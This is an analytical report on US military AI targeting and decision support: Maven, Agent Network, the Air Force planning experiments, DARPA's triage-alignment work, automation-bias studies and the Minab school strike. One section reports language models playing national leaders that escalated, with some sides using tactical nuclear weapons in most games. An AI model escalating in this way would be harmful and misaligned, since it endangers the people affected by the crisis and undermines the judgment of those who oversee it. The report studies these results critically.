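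The US military has expanded its use of Maven before completing the paperwork. Every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to obtain accounts since 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The Marines have also replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reported that Stanley told a conference the Pentagon was extending the platform to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data. He said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and that the war with Iran had shown him that planners needed a 90-day view of their munitions.

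### Did 20 people really do the work of 2,000?

The most quoted figure about Maven is that about 20 people did targeting work that took about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from a 2024 study by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which compared the XVIII Airborne Corps' targeting cell with the 2003 cell on time-critical targets, those that staff had to strike quickly or lose. According to the study, the corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in American history. CSIS attributes the result to Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024, whereas Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022.

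The comparison is between an exercise and a war. Exercises can be demanding, but their organisers know where the targets are, and targeting mistakes don't kill civilians. The two headcounts may not be comparable either. In the passage that CSIS quotes, the corps had roughly 20 people "in its targeting cell", while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. The study may have counted only the cell's members for the corps but included wider support staff for 2003. The corps also had support from outside its cell, including the people at NGA who produced the detection models.

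Still, the labour saving would be remarkable even if it were several times smaller than the headline figure. Neither CSIS nor *Beyond Targeting* gives an error rate for the 20 people or the 2,000, so the ratio doesn't show whether the smaller team misidentified more trucks than the larger one. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but offers no measurement to support this.

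Other claims about speed have the same gap. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, add a further fivefold increase. The director of NGA said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people shared that output and did nothing else, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Nobody has reported a staff working at that rate, and a commander could use the time saved either to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them.

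### Iran and Venezuela

According to CSIS, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Stanley has said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Taken at face value, these figures imply an average of about 340 targets a day, or one roughly every four minutes, with about three times as many on the first day.

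The official figures support the claim that American forces hit these numbers of targets and used Maven while doing so, but how much Maven contributed to the pace is an inference. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that news stories and Central Command's own statements "suggest" AI tools made the tempo possible. CSIS goes further and calls the first day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, but does not explain its baseline. The number of available aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can strike, and planners had probably listed many fixed sites, such as air bases, before the war began.

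The published totals do not include how many targets Maven found first, how many of its suggestions staff rejected, or how many strikes hit the wrong thing. *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (Washington Examiner, 2026) partly answers the first question, citing a Washington Post story that Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude suggested hundreds of targets and supplied precise locations. If the total for the whole campaign was also in the hundreds, most of the 13,000 targets came from somewhere else, and Maven perhaps only displayed them. But the Post published its figure while the war was still in progress, so the final number could be much higher.

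US officials have consistently said that humans make the final decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote on 11 March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Palantir also says that people select and approve targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a syndicated Reuters story. Even a former senior defence official who sharply criticised the Pentagon's secrecy told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, although viewers of Stanley's demonstration could easily think it was.

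All of these statements are about the final decision, not how much of the choosing the software did before it. Judging whether the approval makes much difference requires evidence about how people behave and investigations of strikes that went wrong. The former official also said that, with its new status, Maven could change from a system that produces targets for people to review into a command-and-control platform from which forces do the targeting, which the official called "a big deal."

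Far less is public about Venezuela. CSIS mentions reports that the Pentagon used Claude through a Palantir system in the early 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then the country's president. CSIS does not identify the system as Maven or describe what Claude did. The model could have summarised documents, translated messages or helped to plan the raid, so citing the operation as a case of AI-supported targeting is a guess.

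### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, a system of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Defense One (2026) reported that the agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Agent Network is the second of seven projects in the Pentagon's January AI strategy. Its main suppliers are Palantir and Lumbra, a company whose technology coordinates AI agents.

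In public demonstrations of Maven, the user starts by choosing an object on a map. With Agent Network, the software would start the process. In a hypothetical case, it might detect a change in a unit's radio traffic and new tracks leading to trees in a satellite photograph, then send a commander three possible responses without being asked. The project's stated uses include operational planning and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk. This resembles the future predicted in the revised joint targeting doctrine, except that Agent Network is supposed to leave the decision to a commander.

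The Pentagon said at the launch that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight. Even within the first limit, the agents shape a commander's decision because they filter which developments and options the commander sees. If they present three options and omit a good fourth, the commander is much less likely to notice the omission than to spot a bad option among the three.

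The Pentagon describes Agent Network, its project for AI-enabled battle management and targeting, as "launched". Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, an article by a company that runs events for defence contractors, calls them the initial partners and describes most of the system's functions in the future tense. This suggests early work with three headquarters, but does not show that staffs rely on Agent Network in operations. No test results appear to be public.

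The project is separate from the agents that Pentagon staff build for themselves on GenAI.mil, the department's general portal for AI tools. An unnamed Pentagon source told Breaking Defense that staff had created more than 100,000 of these agents within five weeks, for jobs such as drafting reports and analysing images.

### The case for uses beyond targeting

In a July 2026 report for CSET, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI decision support can help with much more than targeting. They say it suits almost any recurring military process in which staff gather large amounts of mismatched data, interpret it, decide and issue orders. The report works through two example systems, neither of which exists.

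The first is ammunition for Army artillery. Maven has helped the XVIII Airborne Corps fire faster, but guns that fire faster run out of shells sooner. Unless resupply also speeds up, the delay just moves from targeting to resupply. Decision-support software could forecast which units will run short and propose ways to reach them. Stanley's wish for a 90-day view of munitions reflects the same problem on a larger scale.

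The second is the joint air tasking cycle, in which planners match aircraft, crews and weapons to targets for the coming days. It needs 72 hours of lead time because planners have to coordinate each sortie with many others, but a target such as a launcher can move far in that time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could shorten the cycle considerably and free some of the staff, while preserving quality and human judgment.

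They think writing the software would be easier than getting it the data it needs. Much of the data needed to forecast a shortage of shells, for example, is in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that individual units have designed for themselves, where a program cannot reach it. They therefore want the Pentagon to make the data available first. They also recommend copying the XVIII Airborne Corps' practice of having operators and software engineers work together, and deploying the new tools to command centres during real operations so that both groups learn from their use.

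The argument about data is persuasive and would hold even if the software turned out to be mediocre. The promised gains are much less certain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect improvements on the scale of "20 do the work of 2,000", but they extrapolate from one corps' targeting exercises to processes with different bottlenecks. Faster resupply planning, for example, does not shorten the time trucks need to deliver ammunition. Their proposal to learn during real operations also needs more caution than the targeting record might suggest. Resupply is a safer place to start than strikes because approving a bad plan does not immediately kill anyone, but an artillery unit may run out of ammunition under attack a day later.

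## What have experiments found about plans and decisions made by machines?

In Air Force experiments, planning software has produced options far faster than military staff, and in one case the best program also made far fewer errors. But the Air Force has published selected figures instead of full results, and one of its generals has acknowledged that some machine-made plans were not workable. Other researchers have tested whether people will delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm that shares their priorities, and how language models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis.

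### The Air Force's planning sprints

The main experiments are called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each is a two-week event in Las Vegas where programmers write planning software. Air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft during a fight, then try the software in a simulated battle. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 choices, and the first three experiments each addressed one, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A later event, MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), combined the three.

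| Experiment | Task for the software | Who built the tools | Who tried them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend what to do about an object, such as strike, rescue or resupply | Four companies and one military team | American and Canadian battle managers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon for an identified target | Six companies and one military team | US Air Force battle managers |
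| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft whole courses of action | Six companies and one military team | American, Canadian and British personnel |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Six companies and one military team | US Air Force and Space Force personnel |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and draft courses of action | Companies and military teams | Air Force and Space Force crew under a Space Force leader |

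In DASH 1, battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then through a similar one with the new software. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) quotes the officer in charge as saying that average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". The Air Force gave only these ratios, not the underlying times or counts. Because the assisted run came second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. An older Army experiment, described in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), avoided this problem by giving the same tasks to two teams of eight officers, only one of which had planning software. It found no sign that the software made planning more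 formulaic, though two teams are too few to settle that.

### How much faster was DASH 2?

There are at least three estimates of how much faster machines were than people in the Air Force's experiments. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind them, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on that team, said that software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, which means the software delivered its list 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the figure at 400 by comparing the time taken per plan. Ohlund's lower figure may include the time people spent reading the options and choosing one. If so, it is the most useful of the three, because a commander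 has to wait for the decision as well as the list.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 options for each problem, far more than anyone could read in time, so the tools' ranking of the options mattered more than their number. The same official account reported that the software was about as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options. If the share of bad options was the same, the software also produced about 30 times as many bad ones.

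Claude told reporters that the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer would immediately spot a plan to send a tank on an air mission, but could easily miss that a missile suited to the target was unsuited to the weather. Catching such an error takes expertise, and the time spent checking reduces the time the software saves.

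Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left little time for checks, and expected later versions to improve. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Officials estimated that a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent, but that figure did not come from a second run.

The tools helped Air Force battle managers consider less familiar options, a benefit that the speed figures don't measure. The scenarios included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites, which the managers know less well than their own aircraft. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he would automatically send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

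### The 97 per cent result

The most impressive figures came from DASH 3, where software generated courses of action in under a minute. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 per cent of those from the best tool were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce.

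This compares the best machine with typical people. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. It also does not appear to have published the criteria for a valid plan or named the people who applied them. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company with the 97 per cent tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use beforehand. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this work as the data changed.

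The people in DASH 3 worked under harder conditions than in their normal jobs. Organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them an hour to work on problems outside their usual training, with about 20 pages of new material. The data were unclassified approximations of what they normally use. The software worked from the same briefing but retained all of it. DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that software can help a staff deal with unfamiliar material quickly, but weaker evidence that it would outperform experienced planners at a familiar task, such as an ordinary airstrike.

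The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example from DASH 2. People introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A high score in DASH 3 is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described. One participating lieutenant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but in need of work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

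### Joining the tools together

At MASH, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between different companies' programs. One program recommended an action, the next chose a weapon, and a third added the supporting aircraft and timing. A captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but could complete five or six in that time with the tool (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one team's experience, and the team had also had another week of practice by then.

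In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said analysis of the data was continuing but early trends resembled the previous results. The share of plans that were valid does not appear to be public. That figure matters more here than in the earlier experiments because mistakes can accumulate along the chain of programs. If each of three programs were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73 per cent of the time.

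Organisers of the July 2026 experiment changed the rules of engagement while the simulation was running, Henley reported in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. This is a valuable test because software that keeps planning under the old rules could propose an unlawful strike. The official account gives no figures for how well the tools handled the change or for their speed.

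The Air Force ran all these experiments itself. Ohlund's team led or co-led them, and the research laboratory's human-performance staff collected data on the operators. The team had also written the model of 52 choices, and one aim was to test whether that model was valid, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. No independent tester appears to have checked the results, though self-testing is normal for early prototypes and officers were candid about many of the weaknesses. Because the Air Force has kept the companies anonymous, a buyer cannot match the 97 per cent figure to a product.

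Simulation might catch some bad plans before they reach a commander, though a simulator would catch the infrared mistake only if it modelled clouds. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army research project that aims to let commanders test courses of action in a simulator during live operations, which current command software does not allow. The project is still in early experiments.

### Would a medic delegate to an algorithm with the same priorities?

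The Air Force could score plans because its judges had some idea of what a valid plan looked like. DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. Its first subject was battlefield *triage*, deciding which casualties to treat first. The call for proposals, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), went well beyond decision support and sought algorithms that could take such decisions with the human "off the loop".

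To measure a person's priorities, researchers present a series of *probes*, which are questions that force a choice, and use the answers to estimate *attributes* such as willingness to take risks. They then put the same kind of probes to an algorithm and compare the two sets of attributes using an *alignment score*, which notionally runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios built for this purpose, in which each possible answer is labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute.

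Kitware, a software company that built algorithms for the programme, uses a language model to rate how strongly each option reflects an attribute. A simple formula then picks the option closest to the target, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. In a case from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose the target is a medic's score of 0.9 on "merit", the tendency to favour patients who are not to blame for what happened. If the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 and treating the other person first at 0.8, the software chooses the second option because its rating is closer to 0.9. In *ALIGN*, an unadjusted model chose to treat the thief first, while a model instructed to value merit chose the other patient.

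*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from an evaluation that the contractor CACI ran with 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes: merit, favouring one's own unit, concern for one's own safety, and readiness to leave a patient to search for others. Each participant then saw decisions from algorithms that matched them closely, matched them poorly or had not been adjusted, and rated their trust in each algorithm. When they had to choose between the matched algorithm and the unadjusted one, participants delegated to the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

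That is a clear preference, and it matches the 85 per cent goal that Kitware gives for the programme's second phase. The link between alignment and trust was much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only around 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. The medics had to choose between two algorithms, so the 85 per cent figure does not show how many would rather have kept the decision or given it to a colleague. DARPA had originally planned to include a human professional's decisions in a blind comparison, according to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, but the results that McVay and colleagues present cover only algorithms.

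A more serious problem is that people can share a bad priority. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. An algorithm that copied a medic's preference for his own unit could earn his trust and break that rule. Alignment here means agreement with a particular person, so someone still has to decide whose priorities are fit to copy. The second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cyber defence, where the trade-offs include one between keeping data secret and keeping a system running.

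### Can anyone measure how hard an ethical decision is?

Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), tries to measure the ethical difficulty of a situation and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. In late 2024, DARPA announced contracts with seven organisations to build software that generates many versions of a military scenario, of varying difficulty. A launcher alone in a desert would be an easy case. Researchers could then add a nearby clinic, a poor camera image or a shorter deadline, and see where the system's behaviour became unacceptable.

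With a reliable scale, a commander could let a machine act in easy cases and require it to refer hard ones to a person. But the designers have to decide how much a nearby clinic counts against a short deadline, and experts may disagree about that as much as they do about triage. The scale would also work only for difficulties that the system could detect, so a machine that failed to detect the clinic would classify the strike as easy.

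### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also asked general-purpose language models to play governments. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested, which are now several generations old, showed some escalation, often in ways that were hard to predict. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or behave safely, and so would be a poor choice of adviser.

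Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down.

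There are good reasons to doubt that these alarming results predict what a model would do in a real crisis. No real population was at risk, and the models may have responded as if the exercise were fiction, in which crises tend to escalate. The designers chose the scenarios and the available actions. Payne's games also had no human players, so the 95 per cent figure cannot show that models are more aggressive than people would be in the same game.

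*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on individual actions. The study used older models, and the experts were only playing a game. Broad agreement with experts would not make a model a safe adviser if it differed from them on an action that started a war. Before using a model for crisis advice, armed forces would need to test that particular model, with the instructions and information it would have in service, against experienced people facing the same choices.

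## Does a person who approves each strike control what happens?

A person who approves a strike controls what happens only if they have enough time to examine the target, information that does not all come from the system making the recommendation, the competence to recognise a mistake, and the power to stop the strike. American officials often say that a human makes the final decision, but they publish very little about whether these conditions hold. The available evidence comes from accidents, experiments and press accounts of one disastrous strike in 2026.

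Even when a person approves every strike, the share aimed at the wrong target depends on how well reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the mistakes let 10 through, while hurried reviewers who catch 30 per cent let 70 through. If both groups approve all the correct nominations, about 1 per cent of the careful group's strikes are aimed at the wrong target, compared with about 7 per cent of the hurried group's.

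Better software would help, but it would not fully make up for hurried review. If developers cut the number of wrong nominations from 100 to 20 and hurried reviewers still catch only 30 per cent of them, those reviewers approve 14, which is more than the careful reviewers approved with the worse software.

### Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, summarise the causes, drawing on a British Ministry of Defence accident summary and later research. The automated tracking failed, as did the "identification friend or foe" equipment, which is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from threats. An error in an automated decision aid started the sequence, but Patriot units also had an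 established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. On this account, both the machines and the people contributed to the shootdowns.

The accidents show why independent information matters. If the tracking software classifies an object as a threat and the identification equipment doesn't recognise it as friendly, an operator who has only those two sources has no reason to hesitate. Missile defence also leaves little time to ask anyone else.

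In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. They had the power to hold fire and did not use it. On this account, a reviewer who is more willing to overrule the software is not necessarily a better one.

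### What experiments have found about automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reasons to rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn tested for both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

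Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to decide. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

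People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The pattern is plausible, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias than the title suggests. The main measure was switching answers, so someone who dropped a wrong answer after good advice counted the same as someone who dropped a right answer after bad advice. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so taking advice was sensible for many of them.

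The 2026 study comes closer to measuring mistakes. Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

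Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets also paid more attention to testing than the public did, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested.

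Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The table covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number expected if it includes every easier round with AI advice. So it seems to count as rejections the trials in which cadets answered correctly at once, received advice that agreed with them, and had nothing to change.

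Training may partly explain the encouraging result for cadets, though the study cannot show that. The cadets were students, and no lives were at stake. The advice was wrong about half the time, so they had no chance to get used to a reliable system. An earlier review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes as the software improves.

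The experiment could not test for errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A targeting officer makes this kind of error by assuming that the software would have flagged any out-of-date intelligence.

### How long did Israeli reviewers have?

The best-known claims about rushed approval concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Lavender reportedly helped identify suspected militants, and Gospel suggested buildings and other sites to attack. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the military relied heavily on target lists from such systems. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, repeats a claim that personnel approved Lavender's recommendations after 20 seconds. It also notes that the review times, error rates and numbers of targets are disputed.

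The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the published figures baseless. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike.

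If the 20-second figure is right, a reviewer has time to read a summary but not to check the intelligence behind it. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the more important decision came earlier, when commanders set the level of confidence they would accept. Even with ten minutes, a reviewer applying a low threshold will approve many mistaken strikes, because the rules allow strikes at that level of confidence. The public evidence does not settle which account is correct.

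The Cove also describes a hypothetical case in which an Australian officer has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and the officer's lawyer gets 30 of those seconds. It proposes that the lawyer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", that the operator state where the data came from, and that a second officer agree to the riskier strikes. These suggestions are sensible because they give the reviewer more to go on than the recommendation alone. But they are draft procedures that nobody appears to have tested, and it is hard to see how all of them would fit into 90 seconds.

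### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

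The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most of what is public about the findings comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, and from outlets that summarised its story. The findings described here are therefore what officials told reporters, and the final report may differ.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Just Security notes that other buildings on the block belonged to the Guard's navy and were lawful targets. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, satellite pictures showed walls and entrances separating the school from the military area by about 2017, and a football field the following year. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system, and the main targeting database continued to list the site as a military facility.

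| What a reviewer needs | What officials and other sources told reporters about Minab |
|---|---|
| Time | With Maven's help, staff condensed into minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours |
| Independent information | The main database was out of date, and the analyst's note was in another system |
| Competence to disagree | The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams, and no team member reviewed the site |
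| Power to stop | No published account says that reviewers lacked it, but senior officers reportedly ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence |

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* gives the details about time and staffing. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a CNN story about the warnings. If the CNN story is right, people raised doubts before the war, and nobody with the authority to insist on a fresh check did so.

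The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, particularly the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This is an error of omission, the kind that the West Point experiment could not test. No published account of the investigation blames a software malfunction or a misread image. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

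It also remains unclear whether software put the school on the target list or raised its priority. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The Washington Post (2026) reported the same month that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error, but such an error would not rule out that software helped choose the target.

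Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both statements may be true, but they make the staff's reported expectations more worrying, because if users think the software checks the intelligence and Palantir says this is not its job, the check may not happen at all.

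Others have criticised the strike on legal grounds. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House dismissed the mission's report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

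In October, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been all but complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times, which carried the story as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, adds that the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon said the work was unfinished. The causes were still not public on 22 November, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying an article in The Atlantic.

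### People make these mistakes without AI too

None of this shows that people would do better without software. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos describes a battle in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos ordered his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome.

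The Minab case supports the same argument. The analyst's note and the pictures of the football field both existed. A program that searched both systems and compared the database entry with recent images might have caught the mistake before anyone approved the strike. Central Command may therefore have needed more software of the right kind, along with people who knew what it did and did not check.

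Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. Zee News reported that a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg these functions had already found some anomalies. This is the most direct evidence that software can reduce civilian harm in American targeting, but it is weak because the source is anonymous and no figures are public on how many anomalies were real mistakes, how many mistakes the checks missed, or whether the checks stopped any strikes.

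Some experimental evidence also supports this. Among participants in Horowitz and Kahn's survey who had done badly during practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice. When switching answers mattered, they ended up with the right one nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for those who knew least.

Even if AI makes each strike less likely to hit the wrong target, it may not reduce the total number of mistakes. A staff that halves its error rate but strikes four times as many targets will make twice as many mistakes.

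### Should people make their choices earlier?

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University in Washington argue that control lies mostly in the decisions made before an AI system asks a person to approve a strike. By then, they say, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. The person can reject the strike but has little say over the choices that led to it. Requiring approval at every earlier step would give the person a say in those choices, but it would lose the speed that makes AI attractive.

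Annett and Giordano would instead have commanders put their intent, limits and priorities into the software beforehand. They borrow the idea of a frequency spectrum, which separates slow variations from fast ones. The slow part of a system's behaviour reflects things that rarely change, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast part is its reactions to events. They apply a weighting function W(f) to the system's activity A(f), where f is frequency, to get the resulting behaviour S(f). The weighting preserves the slow part and strengthens or weakens the fast part depending on the mission, the risk and the conditions.

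In a hunt for a mobile missile launcher, for example, a commander's order to keep strikes away from a village would belong to the slow part, and a drone's change of route to avoid a radar would belong to the fast part. The weighting would let the drone change its route freely without relaxing the limit on strikes near the village.

Annett and Giordano's criticism of last-minute approval is persuasive, but their solution is much less developed. They report no experiment or working system, and they don't explain how to turn a judgment such as proportionality into a weight, which is the hard part. They also define S(f) as the system's behaviour in the text but as "supervisory constraints" in the diagram. Their approach probably would not have saved the school in Minab, because even a system with a strict rule against striking schools would have allowed the strike if its database described the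 building as a military facility.

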